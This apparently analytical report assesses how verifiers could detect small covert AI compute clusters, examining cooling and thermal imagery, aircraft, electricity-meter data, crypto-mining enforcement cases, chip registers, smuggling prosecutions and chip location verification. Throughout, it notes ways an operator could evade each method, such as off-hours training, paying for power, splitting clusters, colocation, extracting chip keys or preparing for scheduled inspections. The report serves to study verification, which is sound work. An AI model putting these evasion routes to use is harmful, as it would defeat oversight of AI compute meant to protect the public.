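The 3% figure is weaker support for this than it seems. The survey counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so 3% is around 175,000, and the category includes buildings nine times as large as the one Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The clearest sign of a cluster is the amount of cooling relative to the size of the building. Engineers commonly allow about 100 watts of cooling per square meter for an office. A 10 MW cluster in 2,000 square meters needs 5,000 watts per square meter, 50 times as much. Few other buildings of that size would need so much, and most of those would be factories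 or ordinary data centers.

Even some large data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard design is one example, according to Epoch AI, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. If each chip and its share of the server drew only half a kilowatt, 20,000 of them would draw 10 MW. Epoch AI's staff can recognize these buildings because Amazon has built many of them to the same design, but they might not recognize a one-off data center of an unfamiliar design. Epoch AI expects buildings without obvious outdoor fans to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

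A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1 MW of cooling. One large air-cooled chiller, a long box with fans on top, can provide this, although a careful operator would install a spare. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized office buildings use the same machines. Three percent of US commercial buildings, or about 177,000, are candidates.

An analyst could shorten this list by comparing cooling with floor area, as with a 10 MW cluster. In a building of 2,000 square meters, a 1 MW cluster needs five times the cooling of an office that size and might look odd. In a building of 10,000 square meters, it needs no more cooling than an office would, so the operator could avoid suspicion by choosing a larger building.

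Comparing old and new images would help more, because a recently converted warehouse would have a new chiller. But chillers last about 20 to 25 years, so American owners probably replace 7,000 to 9,000 building chiller systems a year, and those would look new too. An inspectorate might manage that many visits in one country if it had good reasons to make them, but almost all the sites would be ordinary buildings such as hotels and hospitals.

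The outdoor part of a 0.1 MW cluster's cooling system has the same shape as the equipment on a shop or restaurant, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing on the outside is distinctive. About 2.5 million US commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units. The smallest cluster useful to a thief, sixteen H100s, gives off about 20 kilowatts of heat, which the central air conditioners of two American houses could remove.

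These percentages are for American buildings. In a cool country where few shops have air conditioning, a new row of condensers would stand out more, but the operator could probably cool the cluster with outside air instead for much of the year.

### A test of automated searching

Nobody could inspect millions of buildings by eye, so a wide search would need software. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His program, *Data Center Classifier* (2025), tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in the test but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

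These results fit the pattern in cooling equipment, but four sites are too few to show where detection fails. A program that could find half of all data centers below 10 MW would still miss four in a row one time in 16. At 95% confidence, the four misses rule out only detection rates above about 53%. They also don't measure detection between 3.2 and 10 MW, where the program may start to work.

The perfect score on large sites is just as hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites there were or how Clymer chose them. With 10 sites, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, while with 100 it would almost certainly be above 95%. They also don't report a false-alarm rate, and a program that found every large data center would be of little use if it also flagged every large supermarket.

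Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this one piece of open research, that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, because the software would need many training images and would still have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings. Better image-recognition software could move the limit below 10 MW, but it is unlikely to help with a cluster whose outdoor equipment is identical to a restaurant's.

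Even after analysts correctly identify a data center in satellite images, an inspector still has to check what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centers from those that store files or run websites. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), images will probably be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

### What a thermal camera could add

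Chillers at hotels and data centers look the same but may run at different times. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers might stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because their chips and cooling run constantly. Thermal cameras might detect this pattern if they could pick out the building's heat.

The easiest way to judge this is to divide the heat by the building's floor area. The table compares a 100-kilowatt cluster with other heat sources. The office and supermarket figures are rough averages of US electricity use over a year.

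| Heat source | Watts per square meter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary office | 15 to 20 |
| 100-kilowatt cluster in a building of 2,000 square meters | 50 |
| Supermarket | 50 to 60 |
| 100-kilowatt cluster in a building of 500 square meters | 200 |
| Midday summer sun on a roof | up to 1,000 |
| 100-kilowatt cluster in a 12-meter container | about 3,400 |
| 10 MW cluster in a building of 2,000 square meters | 5,000 |

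In a building of 2,000 square meters, the cluster gives off about as much heat as a supermarket of the same size. At midday the sun delivers up to 20 times as much heat to the roof, so a night image would be much more useful. The cooling system carries away nearly all the cluster's heat before it can pass through the roof. On a cold night, a well-insulated roof loses only about 5 watts per square meter, much like any other heated building's. If all the cluster's heat passed evenly through the roof, it would warm the surface by about 2 to 5°C, depending on the wind.

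The heat is concentrated at the outdoor condensers, which might cover 10 square meters in total. Whether a satellite can detect them depends on its resolution. Thermal infrared has a wavelength roughly 7 to 20 times as long as visible light, so a lens of a given size produces a correspondingly blurrier image. The thermal pixels of the US government's Landsat satellites are about 100 meters wide. If the condensers were 10°C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the average temperature of such a pixel by 0.01°C, which is far too little to detect.

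Newer commercial cameras have much finer resolution. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that resolution, each pixel covers about 12 square meters. The same condensers would warm a single pixel by about 8°C, or several neighboring pixels by a few degrees each. A sensitive camera might well detect that, so the main obstacle is again the number of similar machines.

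Night images in winter would rule out many of these buildings, since most offices don't need cooling then. Supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges would remain, because their equipment runs all night in every season. If only 5% of the 2.5 million US buildings with packaged units had such equipment, about 125,000 would still look like a cluster. A standalone container might be easier to find. A refrigerated shipping container usually draws less than 10 kilowatts, so one giving off 100 kilowatts of heat would be unusual.

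A verifier would need several images of each building to show that it stayed warm day and night. Each Landsat satellite returns to the same place every 16 days. High-resolution cameras cover a much narrower strip, so their owners generally point them at chosen targets instead of mapping whole countries. Clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light, and they cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time. If a satellite could photograph a building every four days and a third of the attempts were clear, a verifier would get one usable image every 12 days, and collecting six would take more than two months. It would take longer in places with a long rainy season.

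SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", which can't be literally true because clouds block its camera. The company also claims that its images can show a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. That is plausible for a large site whose location the customer already knows.

SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's main facility in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the United States. The image shows heat from the facility's cooling systems and substations. SatVu sells images to investors and has good reason to choose a spectacular subject, so we can learn little from this image about detecting a cluster with a few air conditioners. The Federation of American Scientists expects images with 3.5-meter resolution to show useful details of buildings,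 but lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

An operator near water might not need outdoor condensers. Teague and his co-authors examined a seabed cluster drawing 150 to 200 MW and judged that thermal cameras would probably miss it unless the water was shallow and calm. A cluster of 100 H100s would produce at most a thousandth as much heat, which 24 liters of water a second could carry away while warming by only 1°C.

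### Aircraft and drones

Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites because they fly much closer. Koopmanschap and Barten say aircraft can capture details a few centimeters across and photograph buildings from the side, a view most satellite images lack. A side view could show vents and wall-mounted condensers, or the cooling system of an Amazon building where the cooling is hard to analyze from above. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to identify equipment and work out when a data center has started operating.

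Photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The company had permits to install only 15 temporary turbines. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The Federation thinks satellite images could also have revealed the violation, but with either method, somebody had to suspect the site first.

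Aircraft have the same weakness as satellites when the cluster is small, because they show only the outside of the building. A low-flying thermal camera could show that all six condensers behind a shop were running at three in the morning in January, but not whether they were cooling chips or frozen food. Searching a whole country by drone would also be impractical, because a drone covers so little ground. Aircraft are better suited to checking a short list of addresses.

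Aircraft also need permission. Under international law, a state controls the airspace above its territory but not the orbits that satellites use. A government hiding a cluster can therefore refuse a flight, or shoot down an aircraft that comes without permission. Some governments have agreed to such flights. The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with cameras that could include thermal sensors. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

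Inside a cooperative country, the obstacle may be privacy law. In 1992, US federal agents who suspected a man in Oregon of growing marijuana pointed a thermal camera at his home and found that the garage roof was unusually warm. His lamps gave off much less heat than 100 H100s would, but the agents already knew which house to scan. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that they had needed a warrant to use the camera.

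## Can electricity records find a small cluster?

Besides detecting a warm roof, the federal agents in the *Kyllo* case had subpoenaed the man's electricity records and judged his use abnormally high. An AI cluster leaves a similar record with any utility that supplies it. One hundred H100s, drawing about 0.1 MW, use 72,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a month, as much as 80 American homes use. Sixteen use about 14,400 kWh, as much as 16 homes. Either amount would stand out in a single house but might not in a shop or a small factory.

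### A load that hardly changes

Most businesses use far more electricity during working hours than at night. A cluster that is training a model runs around the clock for days or weeks, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect its load to be high, continuous and flat. Engineers measure flatness by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak load. An office that averages 40 kW and peaks at 100 kW has a load factor of 40%, while a training cluster's would be close to 100%.

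An old-fashioned meter gives only a monthly total. A business that draws 200 kW for 12 hours a day and nothing at night uses the same 72,000 kWh as a cluster that draws 100 kW all the time. A smart meter records use every 15 to 60 minutes, so it would immediately show the difference between the two, as well as the day a large new load started.

The electricity load from inference may rise and fall with demand. An H100 waiting for requests draws only a small fraction of its full power, so a cluster serving a stolen model to users in one time zone could use more electricity during the day than at night, much like an office. Agents that work all night would flatten the load.

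A patient operator could also imitate an office's electricity use. A training run of 10²³ FLOP takes 29 days on 100 H100s. If the operator switched the chips on for only ten hours a day, the run would take 70 days, and the smart meter would record the usage pattern of an ordinary working day.

### Other customers with flat loads

The supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges that need cooling all night also use electricity steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten also list hospitals, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and legal cryptocurrency mines as steady users. The US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

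Ordinary data centers are the closest match. Koopmanschap and Barten give upper estimates of 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and 30,000 above 0.1 MW worldwide. These figures come from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) and are the upper ends of 70% confidence intervals, so the true numbers could have been higher even in 2023. They also predate most of the recent construction of AI data centers. *Compute at Scale* puts about a third of all data centers in the United States and a fifth in China. The number above 1 MW must lie between the two estimates, a very wide range.

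A cluster of 100 H100s could hide among mid-size commercial electricity customers, but the United States probably has fewer of these than the millions that Koopmanschap and Barten give. American commercial customers buy roughly 1.4 trillion kWh a year, and a constant load of 100 kW uses 876,000 kWh a year, so the total would supply only 1.6 million customers of that size. Many customers are much larger, and small shops use some of the electricity too, so the number at or above 100 kW is probably a few hundred thousand.

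That is still a long list, but it is much shorter than the list of 2.5 million buildings whose outdoor cooling equipment resembles a small cluster's. A utility could shorten it further by keeping only the customers with flat loads and comparing each one's use with its stated business. A draw of 100 kW at three in the morning makes sense for a frozen-food warehouse but not for a furniture warehouse. The comparison works less well for 16 H100s, which draw 20 kW. That is only two or three times the average for an American commercial customer, so a busy restaurant would be enough to hide them.

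### What illegal cryptocurrency miners reveal

Police and utilities in several countries have spent years looking for hidden computers that run all day and give off a lot of heat. Bitcoin miners run machines that repeat a simple calculation to earn digital coins, and many steal the electricity. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), found miners stealing electricity at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (Yunus and Yusof) puts the losses at RM4.57 billion, about $1.1 billion. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) calls the premises suspected mining sites, so the count may include some mistakes. Malaysian authorities have also seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

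Many of these sites were about as small as the clusters a thief might use. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor found 71 machines in three houses and a shop-house, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). Malay Mail's *Hilir Perak police seize 41 machines in suspected illegal bitcoin mining raids* (2026) describes three raids that found 24, 9 and 8 machines.

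Iran's figures come from its electricity companies, as reported by CoinDesk (2021), Forkast and WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*. Where a report gives only the number of machines, the table's figure is an estimate based on 2.3 to 3.3 kW per machine, the range in the Iranian data.

| Where and when | Sites | Machines or total load | Average load per site |
|---|---|---|---|
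| Iran, 18 months to January 2021 | 1,620 | 250 MW | 154 kW |
| Iran, by late 2021 | 5,380 | 216,758 machines | 90 to 130 kW |
| Tehran Province | 104 | 3,359 kW | 32 kW |
| Johor, January 2025 to June 2026 | 16 | 158 machines | 23 to 33 kW |
| Hilir Perak, January 2026 | 3 | 41 machines | 30 to 45 kW |
| Johor, July 2026 | 4 | 71 machines | 40 to 60 kW |

A site drawing 23 to 154 kW could power roughly 20 to 150 H100s. Investigators have found thousands of computing sites this size, but the share they find is much harder to estimate. A telecoms expert told DW that Malaysia's loss figure covers only premises that were found and inspected. Malaysia's deputy energy minister has estimated the losses at RM700 million a year (Malay Mail, *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister*, 2026). That is slightly less than the average yearly loss from all the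 sites already caught, so the estimate probably includes few or no undetected sites.

Iran's seizures of illegal crypto-mining machines give a rough idea of the share that authorities can find. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) reports that the state electricity company, Tavanir, had confiscated 240,000 machines by February 2025, and that three times as many were thought to be still running. That would mean the authorities had found a quarter of the total. An official quoted by WANA put the number of active machines at 427,000, which would make the share more than a third. Neither is a proper detection rate, because Tavanir seized the machines over three years, during which miners could replace them. The company also has a motive to blame blackouts on miners.

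### How the miners were caught

Stolen electricity gives a utility an unusually clear signal. TNB is testing meters on the local transformers that supply groups of customers. Suppose a transformer serves 100 houses that together use 50 kW, and a miner in one of them takes another 50 kW through a cable that bypasses the meter. The transformer's meter would show 100 kW, but the customers' meters would total only 50 kW. The wires lose some electricity as heat, but nowhere near half. The utility can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about computers, and it only has to search one neighborhood.

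TNB also installs smart meters to catch tampering quickly, keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises, and asks the public for tips. eTeknix reports that a Malaysian operation seized nearly 2,000 machines after local residents complained. Neighbors may notice the noise or heat, and operators evidently worry about this. *Malaysia Loses Over RM4.57 Billion (US$1.1 Billion) To Illegal Crypto Mining Operations*, from the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, describes rented shops and houses with heavy ventilation and soundproofing, though Coinlive is not a strong source.

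The published reports rarely say which clue came first. Police found the four Johor sites after about a month, using intelligence that they and TNB had gathered, but Malay Mail doesn't say whether the first clue came from a meter, a neighbor or an informant. According to Fortune (2021), Iran's government enlisted spies to find miners who had hidden computers in homes and mosques. Electricity records alone were probably not enough to find them.

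### An operator who pays the bill

The transformer check cannot detect an operator who pays for the electricity. If the 50 kW cable in the example passes through a meter, the customers' meters add up to the full 100 kW. The utility then has to decide whether one customer's use is suspicious, which is much harder.

Miners steal electricity because it is their main running cost. The Johor group made an estimated RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month and took about RM67,500 worth of electricity, so paying for it would have used up most of the money. Someone running a stolen AI model has much less to gain from stealing electricity. At $0.14 per kWh, electricity for 16 H100s costs about $2,000 a month, compared with $14,000 to $21,000 to rent the chips. Saving $2,000 a month isn't worth risking half a million dollars' worth of hardware.

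Iran may be a somewhat better comparison than Malaysia, since some of its unlicensed miners seem to have paid for their electricity at subsidized prices. CoinDesk reported that Tavanir, Iran's state power company, said it would fine miners who used subsidized power. But the reports don't separate those miners from the ones who bypassed their meters, so we can't tell how often Tavanir detects miners who pay for their electricity.

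Some of the other clues would remain even if the AI operator paid for the electricity. An ordinary house usually can't draw 50 kW without new wiring, a bill for 36,000 kWh a month would attract attention, and neighbors can hear fans. A sensible operator would therefore choose a commercial building that already had a large enough connection.

An operator could also split the cluster across several sites, as the Johor group did with its machines. Sixteen H100s can run a complete copy of a model like Mistral Large 4, so an operator with 96 chips could put one copy in each of six buildings, with each building drawing 20 kW for the chips. Splitting the cluster would be much less practical for a large training job, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

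### When there is no useful record

Renting space in someone else's data center hides a cluster's load within the building's larger load. Pilz and Heim estimate that 40% of data centers are shared this way. The utility bills the building's owner, and a 100 kW tenant in a 10 MW building accounts for 1% of the total. The owner probably measures each tenant's electricity, but it expects a steady load.

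The operator can also generate its own electricity. A diesel generator supplying 100 kW burns about 650 liters a day, or roughly a tanker of fuel every month. Solar panels for the same average load would cover around 2,500 square meters even in a sunny place, and would need batteries for the night. Both options keep this electricity use out of the utility's records but leave other evidence, such as fuel deliveries, engine noise or a field of panels. A generator for 16 H100s would need only 130 liters a day, which a pickup truck could deliver. Koopmanschap and Barten add that on-site generation may soon look normal, because US policy encourages data centers to supply their own power.

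*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more ambitious option, putting the data center inside a power plant. A 500 MW coal plant typically uses at least 25 MW to run its own pumps, fans and mills, so an extra megawatt for 1,000 H100s could easily go unnoticed. The electricity would also never pass through a customer's meter.

### Searching at home and searching abroad

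A government searching its own territory has the best chance. It can order every utility to search its meter data, then compare the results with business registers and building sizes and send inspectors. A 10 MW cluster would be hard to hide from such a search because a customer that large normally has to negotiate its connection with the utility. At 1 MW, the government would have to account for many ordinary industrial and commercial loads, but it could probably inspect the ones it couldn't explain. At 0.1 MW, the search would mainly catch careless operators, such as those who steal electricity or put the chips in a house.

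Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They rate power monitoring as effective for clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly effective at 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective at 100. If the operator actively conceals the cluster, they expect monitoring to be only partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at the smaller sizes. They judged this from how many other customers have similar loads and didn't test their ratings on real meter data.

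Electricity records can also help after a verifier has identified a cluster. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a facility's energy use to estimate how much computing it has done. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 69,000 hours on one H100. An H100 and its share of the other equipment use about 1 kWh an hour, so reaching the limit takes about 69,000 kWh. A cluster of H100s that has used only 10,000 kWh can't have come close to the limit, while one that has used 100,000 kWh could have passed it or could have only answered questions. Newer chips do more computing per kWh, so the verifier also has to know which chips the cluster contains.

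A government hiding its own cluster controls most of this evidence. It can withhold the utility's records, alter them, or put the chips on a military base that has its own power supply. Foreign agencies would have to steal grid data or secretly measure the grid themselves, and Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They point out that economists have used national electricity figures to question China's reported economic growth. That method can't find a cluster, because China's average demand is more than a million megawatts, and even 10,000 H100s would add less than one part in 100,000. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, partly because secret data centers are hard to find.

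## Can tracking chips show where hidden clusters are?

Scher and Thiergart argue for chip tracking by imagining a state that splits a large training job among many hidden sites, each with 5,000 chips and a power draw of about 6 MW. A determined state could find the electricity, since the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that can each supply tens of megawatts or more. But the state would still need the chips, which very few factories can make.

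Searching for data centers would also waste much of the inspectors' time. In 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. Some non-AI data centers run classified government networks, which no state would willingly show to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both buildings and chips, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

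Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips, unlike using satellite images or electricity records, works in principle for clusters of any size, because each chip has its own identity wherever its owner installs it. This is true only if the records are almost perfect, since a small gap that matters little in a search for 100,000 missing chips could hide a cluster of 16.

### From the factory to the server rack

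An AI chip begins as a design, usually from a large company such as Nvidia. There are no physical chips to count at this stage, but the designer knows how many it later orders.

A factory called a fab then prints the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC dominates this step, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabs are needed for AI chips, so a verifier could station inspectors at all of them.

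Many chips come out of the fab defective, so a manager could hide working chips from a count there by reporting them as defective. If 80% of chips work, a company that wants 20 million good ones has to make 25 million, and understating the success rate by one percentage point could hide 250,000 working chips. Inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed.

Tracking chips would also require knowing who the real customer was. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In such a scheme, the fab's chip count can be correct even though the chips go to the wrong buyer.

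A processor needs fast memory beside it to run a large model. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An H100 uses five of these stacks, so anyone who secretly made a million H100s would need five million stacks. A verifier could check for secretly made processors by comparing the number of stacks produced with the number needed for all known processors.

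The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this too, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative with comparable scale or quality. Packaging is probably the best place to start a register, because each unit that leaves the plant is a nearly complete AI chip.

Server makers such as Super Micro then put the chips into machines, usually eight to each. After that the chips may pass through distributors, resellers and freight companies, which are far too many to watch. The last chance to check comes when the servers are installed, when an inspector can compare the serial numbers in the rack with those recorded at the packaging plant.

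Koopmanschap and Barten think a strict version of this system could work today. It would track each new chip from the fab to a monitored building and block almost all transfers elsewhere. If the system failed, governments could stop production entirely. They admit that stealing chips in transit gets easier as the number a thief needs falls; two servers, enough for a cluster of 16 chips, fit in a van.

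### How many chips are missing

No government keeps such a register. The closest public substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of how many AI chips each large company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten use its 2025 figures, which cover 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

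Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A thief with a stolen model needs far fewer chips, and a million would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

Most of the missing chips probably aren't hidden, because universities and small companies buy servers without announcing it. But Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips at that time. For most of the rest, outsiders knew which company owned them but not which building they were in. Manufacturers have delivered many more chips since then, so unless tracing has improved, the number without a known owner has grown.

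An official register would be more accurate than an estimate from public documents, but even a good one might have errors. A register missing 1% of the 20.2 million chips would omit 202,000 of them. The table shows how many clusters those chips could supply.

| H100-equivalents per cluster | Clusters that 202,000 missing H100s could supply |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 202 |
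| 100 | 2,020 |
| 16 | about 12,600 |

To be sure that nobody had taken 16 chips, a verifier could tolerate only about one missing chip in every 1.3 million. Banks keep accounts that accurate, but a verifier would also have to send people to check that each chip was still there.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar system. Governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors regularly check those declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an early version of this system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. A later version, which gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites, has had no known major failure. Chips should be easier to count than nuclear material, since an inspector can scan a chip's serial number but may have to measure how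 much plutonium is dissolved in a tank. But making a nuclear weapon takes a large industrial effort even after someone has the material, while a thief with 16 chips needs little more than a room with enough power and cooling to run them.

### What smuggling cases reveal

US export controls have given people a strong reason to make chips disappear from official records. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and smugglers have since sent them there through countries with looser rules.

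The case against Greg Lui, a computer seller arrested near Los Angeles in October 2026, shows how false paperwork could hide where chips go. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. A packing list showed one order of 27 H100 servers, costing about $7.6 million, going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

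If each server had the usual eight chips, that single order contained 216 H100s, enough for 13 clusters of 16. The next table gives similar estimates for other cases. Where prosecutors gave only a total value, the estimate is the number of H100s that all the money would have bought at the server price in Lui's order, so it is very rough. The Super Micro estimate is based on $2 billion because the allegation is of "billions".

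| Alleged scheme | What prosecutors describe | Rough H100-equivalents | Clusters of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order in the Lui case | 27 H100 servers | 216 | 13 |
| The whole Lui case | Over $300 million of servers | 8,500 | 530 |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | 2,600 | 160 |
| Super Micro co-founder, March 2026 | Billions of dollars of chips | At least 57,000 | At least 3,500 |

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. In an earlier case, US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet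 Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

None of this shows how many chips are smuggled in total, because prosecutors only charge the people they catch. The office of US Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the price in Lui's order, $800 million would buy about 23,000 H100s. Rounds was promoting a bill against smuggling, and his figure shouldn't be added to the others because the networks may overlap with the prosecutions.

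EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabeled goods and intermediaries that looked like legitimate businesses. A verifier who checked only the paperwork would probably have approved many of these sales. The buyers may well have put the chips in ordinary Chinese data centers, but the same route would work for someone who wanted to run a stolen model and needed only one small shipment.

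Enforcement can also come too late. Prosecutors say Lui's shipments began in 2023, about three years before his arrest. An operator with 16 H100s could finish a training run of 10²³ FLOP in six months.

### Asking a chip where it is

A more direct check is to have the chip reply to messages from a computer whose location is known. Modern AI chips contain a secret number, called a private key, that they can use to sign messages. Producing a valid signature requires the private key, and anyone can check the signature using a matching public key. A signed reply therefore shows which chip sent it, as long as the private key has stayed secret.

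Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how trusted "landmark" servers can work out how far away a chip could be by timing its replies. To check that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends it a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers. A round trip to the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 1,900 kilometers away, would take at least 19 milliseconds.

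Someone who had smuggled the chip to China could slow its reply but not speed it up. Internet delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. This can cause false alarms, because providers in some countries route domestic traffic abroad, and an honest owner's chip may then appear to be outside the permitted area.

Location verification needs little equipment. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add it by updating the chips' built-in software, and fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer.

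"Good accuracy" here means roughly the right country or city. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius has more than four times the area of Singapore. If the operator of a covert cluster keeps the chips within 20 miles of their registered address, the test won't detect a problem. The test also can't show who is using a chip or what for.

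An operator can also disconnect the chips from the landmarks. A chip that stops replying is suspicious, but chips also go silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs, moves and network failures. If 1% of a million registered chips were silent at any time, inspectors would have 10,000 to investigate, and a cluster of 16 chips would be a tiny part of the list. They could narrow the list to chips that had been silent for a month, or to owners with several missing at once. The register would name each chip's last owner, so inspectors would know where to start. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using location data this way, to focus investigations and find stolen or missing chips.

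Finally, someone could extract a chip's private key and put it in another computer. A machine in Kuala Lumpur would then sign the messages while the real chip worked in secret elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. A powerful intelligence agency might manage it, but a small criminal group probably couldn't and would find it easier to disconnect the chip from the network.

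### Nvidia's software and the US Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a tracking service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The first version was optional and estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, which relayed a Reuters report. The service runs a program on the customer's server that sends Nvidia data such as temperature and power use.

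On newer chips, the service also collects signed reports called attestations. Converge Digest explains that Nvidia checks them against its own certificates to confirm that a chip is running approved built-in software. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100, from the previous Hopper generation, can connect to the service but without attestation, even though the demonstrations show that it can sign its identity.

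On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers to check that products are where they should be. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and that nobody outside the company has checked its figure. If that figure is right, the service covers about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. The requirement doesn't cover companies that buy chips for their own use.

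The US Congress may soon require more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not when Eastland wrote.

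Technical objections to the act look weaker than they did in March, when the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its November announcement also suggests that tracking is feasible.

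The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts "periodic" visits to count chips as an alternative to location signals. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly argues that inspectors should come at random or on very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. For 16 chips, that could mean borrowing two servers for a day.

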